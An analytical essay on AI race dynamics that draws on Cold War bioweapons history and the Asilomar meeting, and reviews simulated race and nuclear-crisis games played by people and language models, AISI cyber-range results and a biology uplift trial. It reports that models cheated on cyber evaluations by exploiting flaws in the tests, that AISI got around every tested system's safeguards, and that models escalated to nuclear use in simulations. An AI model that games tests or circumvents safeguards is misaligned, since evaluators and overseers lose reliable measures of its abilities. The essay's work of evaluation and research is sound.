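In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Leitenberg (2014) points out in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators had removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership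 approved a huge expansion of its own programme.

The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production facilities. Seven or eight of its factories could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, and American and British officials then pressed the Soviet government up to fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed. Documents from the National Security Archive show that his foreign and defence ministers also knew of the concealment.

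Many Soviet officials apparently thought that the Americans were cheating. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that former weapons scientists had to attend KGB briefings where they heard that the United States was still developing biological weapons. The heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew this was false, but they did not necessarily tell the people who planned the programme. American openness didn't help much. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, which were about to become cancer research centres, he complained that the visit was superficial.

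The US government had also encouraged Soviet suspicion. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Other parts of the government learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

Historians are unsure how much difference the deception made. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the view of Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme, that the deception may have strengthened a belief Moscow already held. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) adds that Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same. But Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former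 officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to break the treaty. Both could be true, since a false belief could have enlarged the programme without starting it. The Soviet documents that might settle the question are still secret.

Fear of the United States was not the only motive for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted money for Soviet genetics, which was far behind Western research, and he won it by stressing the military uses. He reportedly said that the Communist Party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Some critics suspect American AI companies of citing competition with China for similar reasons.

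Soviet scientists also learned from the American programme. Leitenberg found that virtually every direction of Soviet research after 1972 was already visible in American work before the United States gave up its programme in 1969. Soviet engineers apparently copied weapon designs from reports that the Americans had published or declassified.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical evidence here that a rival may sign a ban and cheat, but it is much weaker evidence that the United States should have kept its own biological weapons. Leitenberg found that Soviet delivery systems could have reached Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the continental United States. The United States and its allies could still threaten nuclear retaliation, so they did not need biological weapons to deter an attack. An American programme would not have exposed the Soviet one, and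 might have given the Soviets more to copy.

Inspections might have helped, but only if Moscow had cooperated. In 1992 Russia agreed to open its military laboratories, then obstructed the negotiations until they ended in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

### Restraint that held

The United States kept its own promise to give up biological weapons. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *United States Biological Overview* says the country has had no offensive biological programme since 1969, and according to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence never managed to find one. The promise was fairly easy to keep because American officials thought the weapons had little military use.

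Biologists had a harder task a few years later, because they wanted the technology they were holding back, recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes, and researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, but they continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded.

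Several conditions made this possible. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of their leaders knew each other. Most laboratories relied on public grants, so funding agencies could enforce the rules. A biologist who ignored the pause would also have had trouble publishing the results, and publication was the main reward for doing an experiment first. The pause lasted only months and cost companies little, because the biotechnology industry barely existed. The precautions also let everyone resume the experiments.

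The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological warfare off the agenda. At the same time, as Zilinskas describes, Soviet military planners were counting on recombinant DNA to produce better weapons. The restraint agreed at Asilomar worked among scientists who published their results but had no effect on a secret military programme. An agreement among the leading American AI companies could have some of Asilomar's advantages, because the companies are few and watch each other closely, but it would have no effect on a secret government laboratory either.

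### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments ordered and paid for the bomb, the missiles and the biological weapons, so a president could cancel a programme by announcing that it was over. Private companies build frontier models with investors' money and earn revenue by releasing them. A government that wanted them to stop would need their consent or new laws, which they could lobby against.

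Unlike ICBMs, AI models also have civilian uses, so a country that gives up a frontier model loses any benefits it would have brought to medicine and business as well as military strength. Biology is a closer comparison, because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. The Soviet Union used this overlap to hide much of its biological weapons programme in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

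An AI model is much easier to copy than a nuclear bomb. Soviet spies obtained American designs, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and factories before they could test a bomb. Someone who steals a model needs only computers to run it. Werner considers the security of model weights the most important factor in keeping the American lead, and doubts that a private company can fully protect them even with the government's help. If Werner is right, a lead in AI could disappear much faster than the American nuclear monopoly did.

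AI has no equivalent of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs and that inspectors can weigh. Belief in a missile gap ended once satellites could count launch pads. Satellites can also photograph large data centres, so a government can roughly estimate a rival's computing power, but they cannot show what the rival's researchers have done with it or what their models can do. Both an imaginary gap and a hidden programme might therefore last longer than they did in the Cold War.

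## Experiments with simulated races and crises

Researchers can repeat a simulated race as often as they like and change one condition at a time. They can't do this with a real race, for example by rerunning the Cold War with better intelligence to see whether the missile build-up would have been smaller. They have tried simulated races with paid volunteers, invited experts and language models.

### Volunteers in a two-player race

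For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited volunteers online and matched them in anonymous pairs. Each volunteer played a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time whether to develop their technology safely, which moved them 1 step forward, or unsafely, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not plan around a known final round.

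Unsafe choices also earned more points. Two safe players earned 1 point each in a round, while two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one played safe, that player got 0.6 points and the unsafe one got 2.4. Whoever had gone further by the end won another 100 points, worth £2.

The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

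Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. In the main analysis, which covers 338 people from the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk. The figure was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, so people did respond somewhat to risk, but Domingos and Han added that group only after seeing the first results.

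The clearest other pattern was that players tended to follow each other in choosing Unsafe. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

The finding in the paper's title has weaker support. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe than those who were ahead, but this result is statistically significant only if the analysis accounts for each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated difference is reversed. Cause and effect are hard to separate because choosing Unsafe also puts a player ahead.

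Patterns found by searching the data deserve less weight than predictions made in advance. If researchers test 20 relationships that don't exist, on average one will pass the usual 5% test by chance. In the type of analysis Domingos and Han had registered, the opponent's last move has a smaller effect and narrowly misses that threshold. They would need a new group of volunteers to confirm the effect.

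The experiment also can't show that competition makes people reckless, because every player had a rival. Unsafe choices earned more in each round whatever the rival did, so even a player who didn't care about winning had a reason to make them. A group playing alone for similar rewards would have provided a comparison.

The game also differs from misuse because the risk falls on the player who takes it, whereas most of the harm from misuse falls on outsiders. A selfish developer would be less careful than these volunteers if other people bore the loss, though a conscientious one might take more care with strangers' lives than with £2. The loser in the game never suffers a setback, however unsafely he has played, but a real developer in second place can still do great harm by releasing a model that is good enough for an attacker.

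### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Domingos and Han were among the authors and supplied the human results for comparison, so the paper isn't a second test of how people behave. Five of the models were small and cheap, although the subtitle calls all seven frontier models. The other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

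Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The next table shows how often people and the five smaller models chose Unsafe at each maximum risk. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
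|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

GPT-5.4 nano's average in this table is close to the human one, but similar averages can come from very different ways of playing. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to group 760 players, 340 of them human, by their moves in the opening rounds. The program found eleven patterns and left about an eighth of the players unsorted. People used all eleven patterns, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. More than half of GPT-5.4 nano's games fitted none of the eleven. Claude Opus 5 also reacted to risk far more sharply than people, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest maximum risk and almost never at the highest.

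A single sentence in the instructions could greatly change the results. In some games, the instructions described the company's executive as cautious or daring. In the models tested on all six descriptions, going from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A claim that one company's model is more reckless than another's therefore means little without the exact instructions. Among the human volunteers, measured appetite for risk made almost no difference.

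Pham and colleagues also ran larger races with two of the language models. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 84% and 87%. In most of the mathematical models, extra competitors make a race more dangerous, but neither language model chose Unsafe steadily more often as players were added. These results are a poor test of the theory because adding players also changed the rewards and made the instructions longer.

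A more basic doubt is whether the models understood the game well enough to know who was ahead. If they didn't, they can't have been reacting to falling behind. Pham and colleagues tested understanding on a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven main models may do better, but Pham and colleagues did not give them the same test.

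### Experts around a table

Both versions of this game allow only two moves, while role-playing exercises let players invent their own, including spying, treaties and war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. At least 39 of these sessions included participants with expert knowledge of AI or its governance.

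A typical session had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. On each turn, a team divided its research effort among AI projects and could take two other actions of its choice, openly or in secret. A facilitator then decided what happened. In one example, the US government and Microsoft together hacked a secret project at the Chinese company Tencent. If a team built the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll usually helped decide whether that AI was safe.

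When the teams published their research, the companies almost always began to race. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it in their own work. Teams commonly stole model weights or research secrets. Often several teams reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so no single team won. Races also tended to split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the same kind of sabotage between real governments.

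Agreements to slow down were hard to trust, because a team could sign one and carry on in secret. But the sessions that ended well almost always involved cooperation between rivals. The most successful agreements included strict checks on compliance and came from teams that had recognised the danger early and built trust over several turns.

The rules produced some of these results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so the racing in the game is no evidence about how real companies behave. The players also had similar backgrounds. They heard about the game by word of mouth, and many belonged to groups already worried about AI. Some may have acted out arguments they had read.

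Three of the paper's four authors helped to design the game, ran the sessions and decided the outcomes of the players' moves. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions and relied on memory for the rest. They acknowledge these biases. Their descriptions of how often something happened are therefore rough impressions, not a sound basis for estimating the chance of a real war.

Such an exercise is better at finding weaknesses in a plan. If players who know the subject can break a treaty by moving their research to a secret project, its drafters need an answer to that before proposing it to real governments.

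Running the game also changed the three facilitators' views. They became much more worried that fears about AI could lead to a war. They also came to accept more readily that China might win the race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. In the break-even calculation, such a guarantee would lower L, the loss if the rival leads, and so weaken the case for racing. But these are the opinions of three people, who assume that China would keep its promise.

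### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. That year, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne cites both results and tests newer models in longer simulated crises.

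Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would really do. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the game replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

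Payne distinguishes tactical nuclear weapons, used on the battlefield, from strategic ones, which threaten the enemy's homeland. His table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation. The percentages match 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so 7% is one appearance.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or threats | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
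|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme move. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down only 25% of the time after a nuclear move.

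Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and Gemini began to discount its threats. Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but just before the deadline GPT-5.2 ordered a broad nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war.

A deadline affects a player in much the same way as a belief that the race has a finish line. If defeat will be final on a known date, the side that is behind has little to lose by taking a desperate gamble. This weakly supports the worry that talk of a decisive AI race could make a crisis more dangerous. The support is weak because Payne set deadlines in only some scenarios, and other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change in behaviour.

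In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint and lost all four against the other models, which had learned that they could advance without much risk. Supporters of racing could cite this result, and it is a fair warning about one-sided restraint in a crisis. But it is weak evidence on whether to slow down AI development, because in Payne's game both countries already have their weapons and are fighting over territory.

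The high rates of nuclear use are hard to interpret because no people played Payne's game, and human players might have escalated too under its rules. Every game ended with a winner, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis with a bargain. A model also loses nothing if its simulated country is destroyed.

Some of the models' apparently strategic thinking came from their instructions. Payne reports that in every game about a rising power, the models reasoned that they had to seize a passing opportunity, but the scenario already specified that the opportunity might not come again. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and models playing that leader then treated unpredictability as a strategy.

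Payne's results are more useful as a warning about the models than as a forecast of what presidents would do. If an army asks a language model for advice in a crisis, it needs to know whether the model will ever suggest a concession. The army would have to test this with its own model and instructions, both with and without a deadline, since GPT-5.2 looked safe in one setting and dangerous in the other.

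### From players to boards and cabinets

A volunteer in Domingos and Han's race made each decision alone, within two minutes, for a prize of £2. A company's board can take weeks to decide whether to release a model and can hear from lawyers, safety staff and investors. A cabinet also has to consider allies and voters. Discussion might make either group more cautious, or people with doubts might keep quiet. None of these experiments tests which is more likely, so their percentages can't predict how often a real company would cut its safety work or a real government would attack.

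These experiments are more useful for suggesting what to look for. If companies copy each other's risk-taking as the volunteers seemed to, a company should tend to shorten its safety tests soon after a rival does, and not only when its own money runs short. Dated records of tests and releases could show whether this happens.

Better experiments could also resemble the dispute over misuse more closely. Researchers could compare players who have a rival with players who work alone, and make a third person bear the loss from any setback. They could then offer the players an enforceable agreement to slow down, and see whether those who had blamed their rival for their own unsafe choices would accept it.

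## Tests of what frontier models add to cyber and biological attacks

Nobody in those experiments could do real harm, but researchers also test frontier models for abilities that a real attacker would want, such as breaking into a computer network. The important question for the dispute about racing is how much each new model adds to what attackers can already do. If a criminal could already carry out an attack with last year's model or a free hacking tool, the new model adds only a little danger.

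Evaluators can test whether a model completes an attack by itself, or they can run an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others without one. Testing a model alone is quick to repeat when a new model appears, but it doesn't show how much a human attacker would gain. Uplift trials do, but recruiting and supervising enough people takes months. The best recent evidence on cyberattacks comes from models working alone, and the best evidence on biology comes from one uplift trial.

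### How a cyber range works

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, often gets access to new models before their release. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. Evaluators give the model a computer with access to the network, software tools and an objective. The model enters commands, reads the results and chooses what to try next, until it reaches the objective or uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. The evaluators repeat the test several times because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

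AISI also gives models shorter, separate tasks. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement of December 2025, success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. But an intruder has to complete a long series of steps, and a single failure can end the attack. If an attack has 32 steps and the model gets one try at each, a model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time completes the attack in about 14% of runs, while one that succeeds 99% of the time does so in about 72%. These figures are illustrative, since a real model can often retry a failed step, but they show how a modest improvement in skill can sharply raise the chance of completing a whole attack.

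AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first AI system to do so, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer version was better, since two equally good models could easily differ by three successes.

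Within weeks of the April result, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Mythos Preview could do something no earlier model had done, but unless OpenAI had relied on Anthropic's work, a model with a similar ability would have appeared soon afterwards even if Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview.

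Test results also depend on the token budget. AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt and found that its performance kept improving up to that limit, so a failed attempt may only mean that the evaluators stopped too soon. An attacker with more money can get more out of an old model, so part of what a new model adds is the same ability at a lower price.

Cheating may also make some scores too high. In July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that reaches the objective through a flaw in the test has not necessarily shown that it could attack a real network, so evaluators have to check how the model reached the objective as well as whether it did.

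### A better-defended network

The designers of The Last Ones planted a weak path for a model to find. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, helped to review the design. AISI planted no attack path in Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to test whether a model could find and exploit a path by itself in such a network.

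Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the network has separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts, and software that automatically detects attacks on individual machines. The models began with access to the network but no login details. They had to gain administrative control of the research systems without instructions from AISI on how to do it.

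Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

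An infrastructure fault cut short another run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20, so 12 straight successes do not show that a model will always succeed. But luck can't plausibly explain the difference between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol. On this range, GPT-6 Astra has an ability that OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lacked.

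The next advance mostly made that ability faster and cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra cut the median time by almost two-thirds and the median cost by about three-fifths. With $10,000, an attacker could buy 23 runs of GPT-6 Astra at the median cost, or 59 of GPT-6.2 Astra. The shorter time also gives defenders less chance to notice the intruder. Zero Energy can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra can break into networks that GPT-6 Astra can't, because both models solved it every time.

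AISI was also surprised by how the models worked. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had not seen a model do this kind of original security research before. If models can do it reliably, defenders can't assume that an AI attacker will only use known methods.

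AISI says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expects to test models from other companies, and the results will matter for the competition argument. If Anthropic's and Google's current models also solve Zero Energy, OpenAI can more plausibly say that attackers would soon have had the ability without OpenAI's models. If they all fail, OpenAI alone has made the danger arrive sooner.

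### How far the result applies to real attacks

AISI cautions that some features of Zero Energy made the models' task easier than a real attack would be, while others made it harder.

| Feature of the test | Likely effect compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| AISI used versions of the models without their cyber safeguards | Easier than using the public service |
| No security staff watched for intruders or responded to them | Easier |
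| AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections, and the systems lacked the latest security updates | Easier than attacking a fully protected network |
| A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended | Easier than starting from outside |
| The network was small and used no cloud services | Unclear, since most organisations' networks are very different |
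| The network had no neglected old systems and no real users who might make mistakes | Harder |
| No person helped the models | Harder |

AISI wanted the models to work their way in from outside, but the configuration error let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise", meaning that the test in effect started with the intruder already inside. The next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation and will test both starting points separately. The result is still good evidence of what the models can do inside a network and, because real networks also contain configuration errors, weaker evidence that they can get in.

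AISI says the results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' skills, because a larger budget, better supporting software or human help could improve their performance. But the results are not a minimum success rate for real attacks, because a company with good security staff might stop an intrusion that succeeded in every run of the test.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that these staff could still make a large difference. The company, which tests AI models' cyber skills, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of short task.

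| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The newer model improved at breaking in but barely improved at staying hidden. Zero Energy mostly tested breaking in, since no person was looking for the intruder. Irregular also found smaller differences between the two models than AISI did. That would be expected if small gains on single tasks add up over a long attack, although GPT-5.6 Sol already scored highly on two of the three types of task, which left little room for improvement there.

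Whether it was fair to test the models without safeguards depends on the attacker. A criminal who uses OpenAI's public service has to get past its refusals and monitoring. DSIT announced in December 2025 that AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time its specialists needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. That is a real obstacle for an amateur but a much smaller one for a determined group. People who steal a model, armies and users of open-weight models can avoid the safeguards altogether, so a test without safeguards is the right one for these attackers.

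AISI did not measure uplift, according to Help Net Security. A skilled team of hackers might have broken into Zero Energy without any model, in which case GPT-6.2 Astra would mainly have saved them time and money. Someone with no training could not have done so alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol would not have done it for them. If the results carry over to real networks, the newer models most help unskilled attackers and groups that want to attack many targets at once.

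### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's own set of rules for dangerous models. It contains capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards are due. The highest level for cyberattacks is Critical. OpenAI says a model reaches it if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every degree of severity in many well-protected, real and critical systems
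- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Some of OpenAI's evidence for giving GPT-6 Astra this rating in September 2026 came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100%. The company worried that the model's training data might have included the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. They were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test it also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers.

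Those two discoveries are the most persuasive evidence here, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has described. The overall effect on security is hard to predict, because it depends on whether defenders or criminals find such flaws first and how quickly fixes reach people's computers.

Irregular judged that attackers could use Astra to threaten real systems, but the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating, since both parts of the definition refer to hardened systems or targets, but there is no agreed standard for how many protections a system needs to count as hardened. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports AISI's later view that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2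 Astra. The second part of the definition fits those results well, because the models received only an objective and worked out their own way to reach it.

A Critical rating shows that a company believes its model has a dangerous ability, but it does not predict how many attacks the model will cause. The rating also depends on the company's own definition and largely on its own tests. OpenAI has mixed incentives, since the rating obliges it to spend more on safeguards but also advertises the model's power. An outside government body's agreement therefore makes the rating more credible than OpenAI's announcement alone would.

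### The security agencies' warnings

On the day AISI released the results, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, argued in the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models had changed the calculation of risk for every organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

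Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. He based this on the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds, and he noted that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, and he did not estimate how many companies were at risk. But he could be right even if the models can't defeat a well-run organisation, because an attacker can choose the weakest of thousands of targets.

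Haigh advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, repair known flaws within hours instead of days, and monitor continuously for intruders. He also told them to review any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. He acknowledged that most of this advice was familiar and said only the urgency was new. The advice matters to the dispute about racing because each measure takes time and money. A company with 20-year-old machines in its factories can't replace them within the few weeks that may separate one frontier model from the next.

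Governments had warned of the danger before Zero Energy. In an earlier assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would give more states and other groups the means to break into computers. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, also issued a warning. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a forecast by the head of the NCSC that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. These forecasts can't confirm one another, because the agencies share information. The test results are stronger evidence because other evaluators could repeat the tests.

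AISI wrote in December that it saw no evidence that the acceleration in cyber ability would slow. That fairly describes 2026, but AISI had just misjudged how long its own cyber range would last, so its view of the next year warrants some caution, as progress could be faster or slower than it expects.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Tests of biological skill are harder to design and interpret, because a model can carry out a cyberattack from beginning to end, but growing a virus takes equipment, supplies and practical skill. Someone with correct instructions can still contaminate the sample. According to DSIT's announcement, models now outperform researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge. This result shows that a model could give good advice, but it doesn't show that a beginner could follow it.

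In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus. Random assignment makes the comparison fairer because talented or motivated people are likely to be spread evenly between the groups.

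The main outcome was whether a novice completed the whole sequence. In the group with AI models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. These percentages match 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, so the groups differed by one success.

The trial had so few successes that it could have missed a large effect. If 10 people in the AI group had succeeded instead of 4, their success rate would have been about twice the other group's, but the difference would still not have been statistically significant by the usual test. The main result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to do the work, but it doesn't rule out that the models doubled the small number who could.

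Individual tasks provided more information, because more people completed them. Hong and colleagues pooled those results and estimated that AI models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The interval around this estimate ran from about 0.7 to 2.6, so the trial is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial uplift. If 25 of 100 novices could complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 35 could with a model, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from fewer than 20 to about 65.

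Averages may also hide the results of the most able participants, which matter most because a terrorist group could succeed through one unusually able member. A small uplift is more worrying in biology than in petty fraud because a single release of a dangerous virus could kill many people.

### Why the trial does not settle the question for 2026

The volunteers used models from mid-2025, and no comparable published trial seems to have tested 2026 models. The cyber results show how quickly a finding that models lack an ability can become outdated. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have concluded that the Zero Energy range was too hard for frontier models, but GPT-6 Astra then solved it every time.

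That comparison doesn't prove that biology will follow the same path. A model can try thousands of ideas against a piece of software in an afternoon, whereas cells take days to grow however good the advice is. Newer models may help novices plan and correct their mistakes without improving their manual skill. According to DSIT's announcement, however, models were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't previously have done. This differs from the main result of Hong and colleagues, but both can be true if models help with some tasks and not yet with a whole sequence of them.

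A new trial could measure more directly what each advance of the frontier adds by giving one group the internet, a second a mid-2025 model and a third a current model. The difference between the second and third groups' results would show what the newer model had added. Hong and colleagues compared AI only with the internet, so even a clear positive result would not have shown which generation of models was responsible.

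Some biological uses of AI involve little laboratory work. Researchers use specialised models to study and design proteins, and developers sometimes restrict access to these models. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether general coding agents could rebuild such models from limited published information. If they can, a better coding model may weaken these restrictions even if it gives poor advice on laboratory work.

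AISI also studied whether developers can make open-weight protein models safer by leaving dangerous material out of their training data. It found that the method was effective and selective, but that its effects might not last if someone trained the model further, which the developer of an open-weight model can't prevent.

### Known weapons and new ones

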